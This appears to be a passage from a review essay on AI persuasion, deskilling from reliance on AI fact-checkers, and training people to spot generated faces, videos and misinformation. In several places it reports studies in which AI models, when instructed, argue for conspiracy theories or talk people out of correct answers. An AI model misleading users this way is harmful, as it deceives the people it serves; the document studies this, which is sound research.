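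Nearly all of this difference came from people whose first answer was correct. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the AI's predicted success in talking them out of that answer fell from 82% to 60%. Confidence reduced the AI's success much less when people's first answer was wrong. The advantage of truth seems to come largely from what the listener already knows, not only from the quality of the persuader's evidence. This would explain why Costello and colleagues found no average advantage, since they selected people who were unsure. It also suggests that sceptics who know a theory well would be harder to win over, though Costello and colleagues' experiments did not test this.

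Being told the correct answers can also protect people from a misleading AI. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI adviser was wrong about four questions in a row, then argued against an answer that people had got right and felt about 95% sure of. If they had learned the correct answer after each earlier conversation, it changed their minds 21% of the time. Without that feedback, it succeeded 48% of the time, no less often than an adviser that had been right until then. People who ask AI about things they don't know will often get no such feedback.

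### An accurate voice among several

Most of these experiments paired one person with one persuader. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) also showed participants other people's responses. Around the 2024 American presidential election, 1,265 participants rated statements about political topics, such as immigration and inflation, on a five-point scale. They then saw three responses to each statement and could change their rating. For some, all three came from other participants, while for the rest, one came from an AI bot that had been told whether the statement was true and used news articles to write a message suited to the reader.

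People who saw the bot's message moved 0.35 points towards the correct answer on average, compared with 0.10 for those who saw only other participants. They could also choose whose responses to keep seeing, and 70% followed the bot at least once. So one accurate source can make people's beliefs more accurate even when it competes with others and cannot reply.

The experiment had no comparison bot that sent everyone the same message, so it does not show that personalising the messages helped. The bot it did use always argued for the truth, so the experiment also does not compare truth with falsehood. Proma and colleagues think a malicious version could plausibly spread misinformation.

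The researchers also report that people with a bot chose to follow more accurate humans, but this result is weaker. To compare the groups, they excluded the most accurate source each person followed. That was the bot for people who followed it and the best human for everyone else. Excluding the best of three humans makes a person's choices look less accurate, so the method itself would produce some of the difference.

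### Being persuadable is not being gullible

These experiments show that a skilled advocate can change people's beliefs. They do not show that people are losing their resilience, because none of them measured a change in people over time. People whom no argument could persuade would be safe from false arguments, but the conversations that talked believers out of their theories would not work on them either.

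The shifts were also modest. Participants in the first promotion experiment began at about 55 on the 100-point scale, so an average rise of 13.6 points left them leaning towards the theory but far from certain. It is reasonable for listeners to shift their beliefs somewhat after hearing a dozen apparently relevant facts from a source that might be honest. Under Bayes' rule, that shift is no longer reasonable once they know the source would argue just as well for the opposite conclusion.

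Participants in the conspiracy experiments agreed to take part after reading that what they saw might not be accurate, but they did not know that the model had instructions to take a side. The warning may have made them more careful than they would be with their usual assistant, but they may also have given the AI more attention and goodwill because they were taking part in research. The experiments cannot show which effect was larger.

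Costello and colleagues also found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while those who used it often were harder to persuade. The finding about frequent users is the opposite of what one would expect if regular use made people credulous, but it is only a correlation, and it includes resistance to true arguments as well as false ones.

Conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes. Belief in a conspiracy theory stayed lower for two months after an AI debunked it, but nobody knows how long belief lasts after an AI promotes one, because researchers had to correct participants straight away. Months of conversation with a misleading assistant might have a much larger effect, or people might grow tired of it, as the quiz takers began to.

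Persuasion was probably easier because participants had no other source to contradict the AI. Nobody else joined the conspiracy conversations, and the quiz takers could not search the web. When the correcting model did contradict the first one, its arguments prevailed easily, but it had advantages that a friend or a fact-checker would not. It had the first model's exact claims, its reply came within minutes, and the researchers had already told participants to expect that the first model had lied.

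## Does relying on AI weaken people's own judgement?

An AI can correct a false belief without making the person better at judging the next claim. People who get used to asking an AI might even become worse at judging claims themselves, an effect called deskilling.

### How help could weaken a skill

*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) describes how relying on AI could weaken people's ability to judge whether evidence supports a claim. Suppose someone reads that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who rarely exercise, but the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. An AI assistant correctly answers that the evidence is insufficient. A reader who trusts the assistant can copy that answer without looking at the trial, whereas one who doubts it has to ask whether the trial studied the right people, which is good practice for judging other claims.

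Trust grows as the assistant keeps being right. In Trattner's model, people combine what they have heard about its reliability with what they have seen:

perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + correct answers seen) ÷ (κ + all answers seen)

Here κ is the number of observed answers that would carry as much weight as the developer's original statement. Suppose κ is 10 and the developer says that the assistant is right 80% of the time. After 20 correct answers in a row, the user's estimate rises to 28 ÷ 30, or 93%, and the user checks less. Each check strengthens the rule that the user applied, but the rule fades between uses. Reading an explanation without checking first strengthens it much less. The user's answers remain accurate throughout, so the loss shows only when the assistant is absent or wrong.

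The model implies that people would learn more from an assistant they believe to be fallible, even if it makes no mistakes while they use it. Trattner has tested this only in simulations based on his assumptions, not with people. But there is evidence for the separate steps. People monitor automated aids less once the aids have proved reliable, and they remember an answer better when they work it out than when they are given it.

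There is also evidence that people follow wrong AI advice. In an experiment by Shaw and Nave that Trattner cites, correct AI advice made people about 25 percentage points more accurate, while wrong advice made them about 15 points less accurate. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports a 2026 study in which advice made people less likely to withhold judgement, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate.

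### A month with an AI fact-checker

The most direct evidence on misinformation comes from *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026). The study followed 67 American and British adults through three sessions, at weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a picture with a headline, were real or fake. Two of the four were AI-generated. Participants then discussed the same items with GPT-4o, which could search the web and had instructions to persuade them of the right answer, and judged the items again. Finally, they judged four new items without help.

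Participants' accuracy rose by an average of about 21 points with the AI's help. When they began a conversation with a wrong answer, they changed it 81% of the time, and when they began with a right one, they kept it 99% of the time.

Participants' accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell by 15.3 points between week 0 and week 4. Almost all of the decline came from fakes, on which accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. Accuracy at the start of each session, before help, fell by 6.8 points over the same period. That drop was not statistically significant, and the plausible range ran from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7.

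The test taken before the AI helped is the better measure of lasting skill, because participants took it fresh, two weeks after their last conversation with the AI. They took the later test at the end of a session of about 40 minutes, after many exchanges in which the AI had supplied the answers, so a low score could mean that they were tired or had stopped trying. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependency or fatigue caused part of the decline, and that people partly recovered between sessions. The difference between the two declines could also easily be due to chance, because it is only 8.5 points and each estimate is uncertain by about that much.

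The study had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so it can't show that the AI caused either decline. The paid volunteers may have lost interest by their third session. The fakes in that session may also have been more convincing by chance, because the researchers seem to have divided their 49 items among the three sessions.

Participants caught fewer fakes but called real items fake no less often, so their sensitivity (d′) fell. This pattern fits quite well with the fakes having become harder to detect, though a real loss of skill would produce it too. It fits less well with Rani and colleagues' suggestion that people who came to trust the AI became less vigilant. Less suspicious people should call fewer items fake, whether the items are real or not, so their accuracy on real items should have risen as their accuracy on fakes fell.

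Participants also discussed only 12 items with the AI over the whole month, which is very little to wear down an ability people use every day. Each test had just four new items, so one lucky guess changed a person's score by 25 points. Of the 105 people who signed up, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks. These losses can't have produced the decline by themselves, since the analysis follows the same 67 people throughout, but those who stayed may not be typical.

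Finally, the researchers removed six items that the AI misclassified, which made it look more accurate than it would be in ordinary use and probably made it easier to trust. An AI that made visible mistakes would help less, but might keep people more alert.

### What the guiding questions show

Rani and colleagues also looked for conversation styles that might build skill. Participants whose conversations contained guiding questions were better at judging fakes without help afterwards (a correlation of 0.29), but they were slightly less accurate while the AI was present. This fits the idea that people learn more when they have to think for themselves.

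This evidence is weak, however. The researchers examined up to 21 conversational strategies, and the result only just reached the usual threshold for significance, so it could be due to chance. The correlation was stronger, at 0.46, with accuracy before the conversation, which that conversation could not have affected. More likely, the AI asked more questions of people who were already good at the task and gave more facts and corrections to those who were wrong. Earlier sessions could also have influenced later scores. Only an experiment that randomly gives some people questions and others answers can separate these explanations.

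### Helpers that ask questions

Two larger studies did include comparison groups. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) tested about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore on genuine photographs, some with false captions. One group used a chatbot that asked questions at each of five steps, such as whether the picture matched the caption and where the claim came from, and gave its verdict only at the end. Other groups received links to sources, a written fact-check or unrelated news.

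The chatbot group was slightly better than the unrelated-news group at telling true from false straight afterwards, by about 0.07 points on a five-point scale. A week later, without help, no group had a lasting advantage. The researchers emphasise that the chatbot group had lost 0.10 points relative to the unrelated-news group, but this is weak evidence that the chatbot did harm, because they measured the loss from a session in which the chatbot had just helped. Most of it would be expected if the initial benefit had worn off, and even the full 0.10 points could be due to chance.

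The results for India look worse. The chatbot group there also declined on claims it had never discussed, which Jaidka and colleagues interpret as a sign that the chatbot had weakened people's judgement of new claims. The American results showed no consistent decline. A statistical model that let the effect differ between countries fitted the data no better than one that didn't, so the national differences may be noise.

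Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, compared an AI that gave a verdict with one that guided people through the evidence. They randomly assigned 640 Americans to one of these or to unrelated news. About ten days later, they tested without the AI those who returned.

| What participants received | Correct straight afterwards | Correct ten days later, same claims | Correct ten days later, new claims |
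|---|---|---|---|
| AI verdict with sources | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| AI-guided exploration | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |

Both kinds of help raised accuracy by about 25 points at first. On new claims ten days later, neither group did better or worse than people who had never used the AI. This is the closest thing to a controlled test of whether an AI fact-checker weakens judgement, but it could have missed a modest loss, since the comparison between the verdict group and the unrelated-news group is precise only to within about eight points either way. It also covered only a single session, so it can't show the effect of asking an AI about everything for a year.

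Ten days later, people in the guided group still reported using more ways of checking claims, but this didn't make their answers more accurate. Asking questions instead of giving answers therefore doesn't guarantee that people learn, at least from one conversation.

People may not notice that they have learned little. Jaidka and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 894 people in the United States and India, in which some received political information from a chatbot and others from a plain list. Those who used the chatbot felt more confident and thought they had learned more, but were worse at telling true claims from false ones.

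### Doctors, students and programmers

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI that flags possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors then had the AI for some examinations but not for others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each performed over 2,000 colonoscopies, so the fall was not due to beginners failing to learn.

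The study also did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Zhou points out that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how many growths they find. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, therefore classes the result as an early signal.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before they had the AI and 27.2% after losing it. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for patients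 and other factors. The trial could have missed a small decline, and the less experienced doctors might have improved anyway with practice.

Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The month-long misinformation study has a similar pattern, with a clear decline just after people had used the AI and a smaller, uncertain one after a two-week break. In both settings, people may have kept most of their skill but paid less attention because they had grown used to help.

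There is better evidence that AI can stop people from learning in the first place. Bastani and colleagues found that high-school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in a later exam than students who had practised without one. A version of the chatbot that gave hints largely avoided this problem. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a trial at the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz about what they had learned, while the others scored 67%.

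In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found that people did worse on their own after using AI for only 10 to 15 minutes. In their better-controlled experiment on fractions, 585 adults worked on 11 practice problems, either with GPT-5 or without it, and then three more without help. Those who had used AI got 71% of the last three right, compared with 77% for the others. In an earlier experiment, people who had used AI also skipped more problems, but the later one found no clear difference in skipping.

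The losses were concentrated among people who had asked the AI for direct answers. They scored 65%, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%, about the same as people who had never had the AI. People chose how to use it, so motivation may partly explain the difference. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the way people use AI matters. In its experiment with 704 people, some users received feedback on how much they were asking of the AI and what this meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved their odds of asking for a complete answer and raised their odds of solving a problem later without help by 51%, which would turn a 50% chance into about 60%.

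These results apply only partly to misinformation. A fraction problem has a method that people can learn and a right answer that shows whether they used it properly. Judging a claim is somewhat similar, since questions such as who took part in a trial apply to many topics. Spotting generated video is much less similar, because most people have had little training in it and seldom find out whether they were right. They therefore have less skill to lose than an experienced doctor.

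Evidence about writing and critical thinking is weaker. Kosmyna and colleagues recorded brain activity while people wrote essays and found the least engagement among those using ChatGPT. This shows that ChatGPT users did less mental work during the task, not that they became less capable afterwards. Liu and colleagues note that the sample was small. They also note that Gerlich's 2025 study of AI use and critical thinking is correlational, so it can't show that AI causes poor thinking.

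Longer use could have larger effects than these experiments capture. Scientific American also describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. No study has followed people who used AI to judge news for nearly that long.

### When dependence is reasonable

Losing a skill does not always leave people worse off. Satellite navigation has made people worse at finding their own way, but most drivers would not give it up to get the skill back. Offloading work to a tool can also free attention for other things. Maier and colleagues argue that offloading does harm when people hand over the work that a task is supposed to teach them. Someone checking a rumour may only want to know whether it is true, not to learn fact-checking, so handing over that work may do them little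 harm.

Even the study by Rani and colleagues can support this reply. Compared with their original accuracy without the AI, participants at week 4 were about 19 points more accurate with it and about 7 points less accurate alone. If both figures are accurate and the AI caused both changes, participants would make fewer mistakes overall as long as they had its help with more than about a quarter of their judgements. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, and someone might not have help with the judgement that matters most.

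Relying on an AI is reasonable only if it is reliable on the questions people ask it. Shaw and Nave's figures imply that advice raises average accuracy if it is right more than about 38% of the time, because correct advice raises accuracy by 25 points and wrong advice lowers it by 15. An AI can easily meet this standard on ordinary questions, but it may not when somebody is trying to deceive the user, because a forger can choose the fakes that the AI misses. Chatbots often fail to recognise generated video, and when Churina and colleagues compared several AI tools on ten claims, Perplexity rated a viral hoax as true.

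People also need a way to notice when the AI is wrong. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI that had given four wrong answers in a row remained persuasive if nobody told people the right answers. The AI's honesty matters too, since Costello and colleagues showed that several leading models will argue for a conspiracy theory when told to.

Users also have to think to ask the AI. An AI that could identify a cloned voice would have helped Del Mastro only if she had used it. AI can do much of the work of checking a claim, but unless software monitors everything people see and hear, they still have to notice that something needs checking.

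Finally, some people need to keep the skill of checking claims themselves. One of the tools in Churina and colleagues' system searches for existing work by professional fact-checkers, and nearly all the claims in their experiment came from collections that fact-checkers had already judged. If everyone relied on AI and nobody did the original checking, such a system would have less to draw on and its users would have fewer ways to find its mistakes.

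### Seeing fakes as practice

People might instead get better at judging false content because they see so much of it. Frequent users of generative AI did better than others in the video experiment by Xue and colleagues, but that is only a correlation.

Exposure to fakes is also poor practice for spotting them. According to Trattner, people learn by trying to check a claim and then finding out whether they were right. Someone scrolling through a feed often doesn't check claims or find out which fakes fooled them. Seeing a false claim repeatedly can even make it seem more accurate, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

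Deliberate practice could work better. Churina and colleagues later recruited 321 more people, who had to check a claim themselves by searching for information and comparing sources. About ten days later, they got 77.1% of new claims right, compared with about 60% in the other groups. This is the most encouraging result for the idea that people build skill by doing the work themselves, but the comparison is not fair because the researchers recruited this group separately and only 45.8% returned for the second test, compared with 67% to 75% of the others. Those who came back may have been unusually capable or keen.

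The instructions also allowed these people to use any tools in the first session, so some may have asked a chatbot. A gain of 16 points or more would be remarkable after a few minutes of practice, and part of it is probably due to which people returned. Those who returned rated the second session only 3.5 out of 5, while every other session scored at least 4.4. Even if this kind of practice works, many people may prefer to ask an AI.

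## Can people be trained to spot generated media?

Most training against deepfakes teaches people to notice signs that a machine made a picture, voice or video. Some courses list visible flaws, such as mismatched earrings. Others let people practise on real and fake items and tell them the right answer each time. Some explain how generators work. Many guides advise people to combine what they see and hear with what they already know.

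Written lists of flaws seem to do little by themselves. When Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg told people which flaws to look for in StyleGAN2 faces, accuracy stayed between 59.7% and 64.3%, with no reliable gain from the advice. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, point out that this advice came without example pictures or feedback. People who have only read that hair can merge into skin may not recognise it in a photograph.

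Kamali and colleagues describe an experiment in which Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel compared five kinds of lesson. Showing people example images and explaining the flaws worked better than written tips, a spot-the-error game, practice with feedback or an account of how generators work. Explaining how generators work can still help. In an earlier experiment that Kamali and colleagues also summarise, lessons on visible flaws or on how generators make faces helped people identify nearly 20 percentage points more of the fakes, but accuracy on real faces fell by 5 points. Those people probably became better at telling real faces from fake ones, but also more likely to answer "fake".

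There is less support for advising people to combine clues from picture, sound and knowledge. Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, asked 195 young adults to judge four short videos of public figures each and report which clues they had used. Participants caught 72% of the deepfakes and recognised 79% of the real videos. Those who combined several kinds of clue did no better on deepfakes than those who used one kind, but they seemed to do better on real videos. This suggests that the advice might make people less likely to mistake real videos for fakes. But the study did not test training, and most people used all three kinds of clue, so the comparison groups were very small. Only eight judgements of real videos relied on the picture alone.

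### General lessons and lessons about one generator

The October 2026 face experiment by Guo and colleagues tested whether lessons on spotting fakes need to match the generator that made them. Each of the 524 participants saw fakes from only one of five generators, before and after a lesson. About half watched a five-minute video about flaws from all five generators and answered ten practice questions. The rest watched a one-to-three-minute video about the generator whose fakes they saw and answered five practice questions. Both groups got the correct answer and an explanation after each question.

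The table shows how often they were right about single faces.

| Generator | General lesson, before → after | Specific lesson, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
| GPT-5's image generator | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

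Every group received a lesson, so practice at the task could explain part of the gains, but it can't easily explain the difference between the two kinds of lesson. With GPT-5 images, specific lessons raised accuracy by 11.9 points, while general ones left it almost unchanged. With Stable Diffusion images, general lessons made people less accurate. For the three older generators, the differences between the lessons could be due to chance.

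Accuracy on real photographs helps explain why the general lesson failed. After that lesson, accuracy on real photographs fell among people judging images from GPT-5, Stable Diffusion or StyleGAN3. The GPT-5 group caught more fakes but rejected more real photographs, and the two changes roughly cancelled out, as one would expect if people had mostly become more suspicious. After specific lessons, every group caught more fakes and accuracy on real photographs did not reliably fall, so people's ability to tell real from fake (d′) must have risen.

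The Stable Diffusion group already caught over 90% of the fakes before the general lesson. If that share stayed the same, the overall drop means their accuracy on real photographs fell by about 14 points. Guo and colleagues suggest that broad lessons lead people to treat a few common flaws, such as blurred backgrounds and odd-looking earrings, as signs of AI in any picture, but real photographs can have these flaws too.

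The 93.9% is a best case, because people in ordinary life rarely know which generator a forger used. They have to be ready for any of them, which puts them closer to the position of the general group. Participants didn't seem to notice how uneven the benefits were, since 89.9% across both kinds of lesson said the training had improved their ability to identify fakes.

### Five months later

Of the 524 participants, 342 returned after five months and retook the final test with the same images and no new lesson. Changes in average accuracy across the 20 combinations of generator, lesson and question type ranged from −7.3 to +6.4 points, and none was statistically significant. Participants are unlikely to have relied on memory of individual images, because only the practice questions had come with answers.

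They also judged 20 new faces each and scored about as well as before. This is weaker evidence that the skill lasted, because Guo and colleagues had not matched the new images to the old ones for difficulty. The new fakes also came from the same generator as before, so the result only shows whether people could apply the lesson to other pictures from that generator.

About a third of the participants had dropped out by the second test. The comparison between the two tests used only people who took both, so the loss of weaker participants could not have kept the average level while the others forgot what they had learned. Those who returned may still have been more interested in the subject and remembered more, but their earlier scores give little sign that they were unusually able. In two of the combinations, they had scored 76.3% and 79.8% just after training, compared with 74.1% and 81.2%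 for everyone who took part.

The follow-up averaged only 34 people per group, so it could have missed a moderate loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell most, from 76.3% to 69.0%, among people who had the general lesson and had to pick the real face from pairs that included a StyleGAN2 fake. That would be about half of what they had gained. Accuracy rose most in the Stable Diffusion group that the general lesson had made worse, perhaps because people had forgotten some of the bad advice. Either change could be due to chance.

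### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Kamali and colleagues tested a longer lesson on 32 US government intelligence analysts. The analysts judged 40 images, watched a 30-minute presentation by an expert, and judged 40 more. The presentation used 50 generated images to show implausible bodies, plastic-looking textures, objects that could not work, impossible shadows and scenes that made no cultural or historical sense. It also included seven real photographs, some with flaws from compression or poor focus, to teach the analysts that a flaw doesn't prove an image is fake.

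The paper reports that training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points overall and by 14.2 points on real photographs, but these figures come from the wrong comparison. Some analysts saw image set A before training and set B afterwards, while the others saw them in the opposite order. The reported effect is one group's improvement minus the other's. If training helped both groups equally, the subtraction would cancel its effect and leave only the effect of one set being harder than the other.

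Accuracy on the same images was about 5.5 points higher after training than before, with gains of roughly 8 points on generated images and 3 on real ones. The paper's signal detection analysis avoids the problem by averaging the two orders. In that analysis, d′ rose by 0.36, while response bias (c) moved by 0.12 towards "fake", which could be due to chance. The analysts therefore got better at telling real from fake, but the paper's claim that the improvement came mainly from real photographs is wrong.

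All the analysts received the training, so some of the gain may have come from practice on the first 40 images. They took the second test right after the training, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasted. Before training they scored 72%, about the same as members of the public who had judged images from the same collection, so their profession gave them no obvious advantage.

Feedback without any explanation can also reduce errors. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, showed 110 people 40 videos with sound from FakeAVCeleb, an older collection. Participants judged each video, learned whether it was real or fake, and later judged the same 40 again. They then did the same with 40 videos from DFDC, another older collection. The study does not establish whether people became better at telling real from fake or only more willing to say "fake", but its published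 average error rates are enough to estimate both.

| Videos | Fakes caught | Real videos called fake | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeAVCeleb, first viewing | 51.1% | 24.5% | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| FakeAVCeleb, second viewing | 61.2% | 25.2% | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| DFDC, first viewing | 46.6% | 27.6% | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| DFDC, second viewing | 61.4% | 25.1% | 0.96 | 0.19 |

Sensitivity rose for both collections, and people were less biased towards answering "real". But they could have done better on the second viewing by remembering some of the answers rather than by learning about deepfakes. If so, they remembered them badly, since about a third of their second judgements were wrong, and they changed 18% of their correct FakeAVCeleb answers and 20% of their correct DFDC answers to wrong ones.

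Participants had already practised on FakeAVCeleb with feedback before they first viewed DFDC, so that first viewing is a rough test of whether the practice carried over. They caught a smaller share of the DFDC fakes than they had caught of the fakes at the start. This result shows no sign of a general skill, although the DFDC videos may have been harder.

### Faces that look more real than real ones

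Some of the most impressive training gains involve StyleGAN faces, which often seem more real than photographs because they look average and familiar. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, by Gray, Davis and colleagues, untrained viewers caught only 31% of the fakes, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Faces Fool Most People, But Photo Training Improves Detection* (2025). "Super-recognisers", people with an exceptional memory for faces, caught 41%. A five-minute lesson on the flaws in generated faces improved both groups by similar amounts.

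A viewer who performs below chance may be noticing a real difference but labelling it wrongly. Suppose someone labels 31% of fake faces and 69% of real faces as fake. Their d′ is about −1. If they learn to reverse their answers, their d′ becomes about +1 and their accuracy rises from 31% to 69%, although they see no more than before. In a 2026 conference study, *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent and predicted by object recognition*, most viewers separated generated faces from real ones well, but many got the labels the wrong way round.

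Training that corrects how people label these features can therefore work quickly. The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes DISCERN-AI, a 15-to-20-minute session that teaches people that well-proportioned, familiar-looking faces are more likely to be generated and memorable ones more likely to be real, the opposite of what most viewers assume. It also tells them to ignore smooth skin and smiles, which don't help distinguish these images from real ones.

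*Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments with 661 people. A training session raised their accuracy at spotting StyleGAN2 faces from below chance to above it. Trainees caught more fakes and called fewer real faces fake, so they had not just become more suspicious. The training still helped in a surprise test 20 days later. Computer models using the same clues reached 94% accuracy, better than the trainees, so the clues contained more information than people used.

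*Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method developed at the Australian National University (ANU). Its 45 participants were trained to attend to overall impressions of a face but were not told how to use them. On faces not used in the training, every participant improved and average accuracy nearly doubled, so it must have started at about 50% or lower. Reversed labels may therefore explain much of this gain as well. A control study ruled out practice at the test as the cause.

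Participants' confidence also matched their accuracy after the training, but not before it. Just answering "fake" more often should not have this effect, so they probably learned to judge the faces better. A Canadian team then repeated the experiment with new participants. UVic's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* reports that accuracy rose by nearly 30% in less than an hour and that people became faster.

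### When the flaws change

Training can become less useful as generators improve. A software update or a different prompt can remove a clue that people have learned, according to Scientific American. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026) reports that many people already rely on outdated clues.

What people learn about spotting generated images can quickly become outdated. Among the faces with earrings that Guo and colleagues catalogued, the left and right earrings didn't match in more than half of the images from each of the three older generators. The GPT-5 images had no mismatched earrings and no faulty glasses or clothing, so someone who had learned to check accessories on images from the older generators would have found nothing wrong.

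The videos in that experiment taught people to look first at the background and overall style, then to zoom in on the face and accessories. People who learned this routine from the general lesson got no better at judging GPT-5 faces, even though the lesson covered GPT-5. A general routine might stay useful longer than a list of flaws, but this result gives little reason to expect it to help with a generator the lesson didn't cover.

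Dawel and colleagues hope that overall impressions will stay useful for longer than small flaws, because these impressions reflect biases built into generative AI. This is plausible for generators that produce average-looking faces, but the researchers have so far tested only StyleGAN faces and say they still need to find out whether the training works on faces from other generators. A forger can also make many faces and choose one that looks distinctive or slightly odd.

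None of the experiments by Guo, Kamali or Dawel and colleagues tested people on fakes from a generator their training had left out. To measure whether training carries over to new generators, researchers would need to train some people on older generators, leave others untrained, and test both groups on a new one. Until they do, the evidence supports regularly updated lessons for people who check images as part of their job, but keeping up with each new generator is probably unrealistic for everyone else.

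### When there is nothing to see

If real and fake items look and sound the same, viewers can't tell them apart (d′ is zero), and training people to inspect them can only shift the threshold for calling an item fake. Viewers of the hardest LTX clips in DF26 flagged about a quarter of the fakes and a quarter of the real videos. Training that persuaded them to flag half the fakes would also lead them to flag half the real videos.

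Training could still teach people when not to trust their own eyes, but its effect on confidence varies. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, specific lessons raised average confidence from 3.41 to 3.78 out of 5. That increase was reasonable for fakes the participants could now detect, but it could mislead them when they saw fakes from a better generator. In the feedback experiment by Hashmi and colleagues, people learned of each mistake they made and still rated their confidence about 12 points above their accuracy. The training tested by Diel, Bäuerle and Teufel improved detection but left people more distressed and less confident in their own ability.

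Some loss of faith may be useful if it leads people to check in other ways. The German newspaper readers who failed Campante and colleagues' picture quiz made slightly more visits to a news source they trusted.

Sometimes checking the thing pictured matters more than checking the picture. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-generated image of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Kamali and colleagues report that Network Rail, which manages the line, stopped trains until inspectors had examined the bridge, delaying 32 services. A trained viewer might have recognised the image as fake and prevented the delay, but this would not by itself have shown that the bridge was safe after the earthquake.

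## Can people be taught to judge claims and resist manipulation?

Because a false claim can come with a genuine photograph or no picture at all, researchers have also tried to teach people to judge what a message says, where it comes from and how it tries to persuade them. These lessons should stay useful longer than lessons about visible flaws, since a new image generator doesn't change how propaganda works. But they can lead people to reject true claims along with false ones.

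### Prebunking

Prebunking is modelled on vaccination. It gives people a warning, which is meant to motivate them to defend themselves, and a weakened example, which shows them what to look out for. The best-known version is Bad News, a free online game in which players pretend to spread misinformation. They win followers by using six techniques, including emotional language, conspiracy theories and fake accounts. Over a million people have played it, according to Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*. In the first evaluation, Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden found that players rated fake headlines as less reliable after the game than before.

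If people believe false claims less after training, their judgement may have improved or they may just have become more suspicious. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) had 353 Canadian students rate 24 false and 8 true tweets, play either Bad News or Tetris, and rate the tweets again. Among Bad News players, belief in the false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations, but belief in the true ones fell by 0.51. The players were no better at telling true tweets from false ones. An earlier experiment with the same design had included only three true tweets, too few to reveal the problem reliably.

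In 2023, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the existing data on the game with signal detection methods. The table gives results, in standard deviations, from eight experiments that Seabrooke and colleagues list. Two of them have separate results for two sets of headlines.

| Year and number of participants | Gain in telling true from false | Shift towards answering "false" |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, about 14,200 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
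| 2020, 198 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 2021, 118 | 0.12 | 1.40 |
| 2021, 110 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| 2021, 480 | 0.16 and 0.07 | 0.39 and 0.07 |
| 2022, 1,216 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| 2022, 968 | 0.13 and 0.05 | 0.19 and −0.08 |
| 2023, 1,002 (India) | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Only the Indian experiment found a sizeable gain in judgement, but it used different headlines before and after the game, so the later ones may have been easier to judge. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 Indian participants, swapping the two sets of headlines for half of them, and found no clear change in judgement or suspicion. Their test was crude, though, because each set contained only two true headlines.

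Supporters of prebunking have replied with a larger analysis. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*. They conclude that both games and videos make people better at telling reliable from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious overall. Van der Linden, one of the researchers, helped to develop Bad News.

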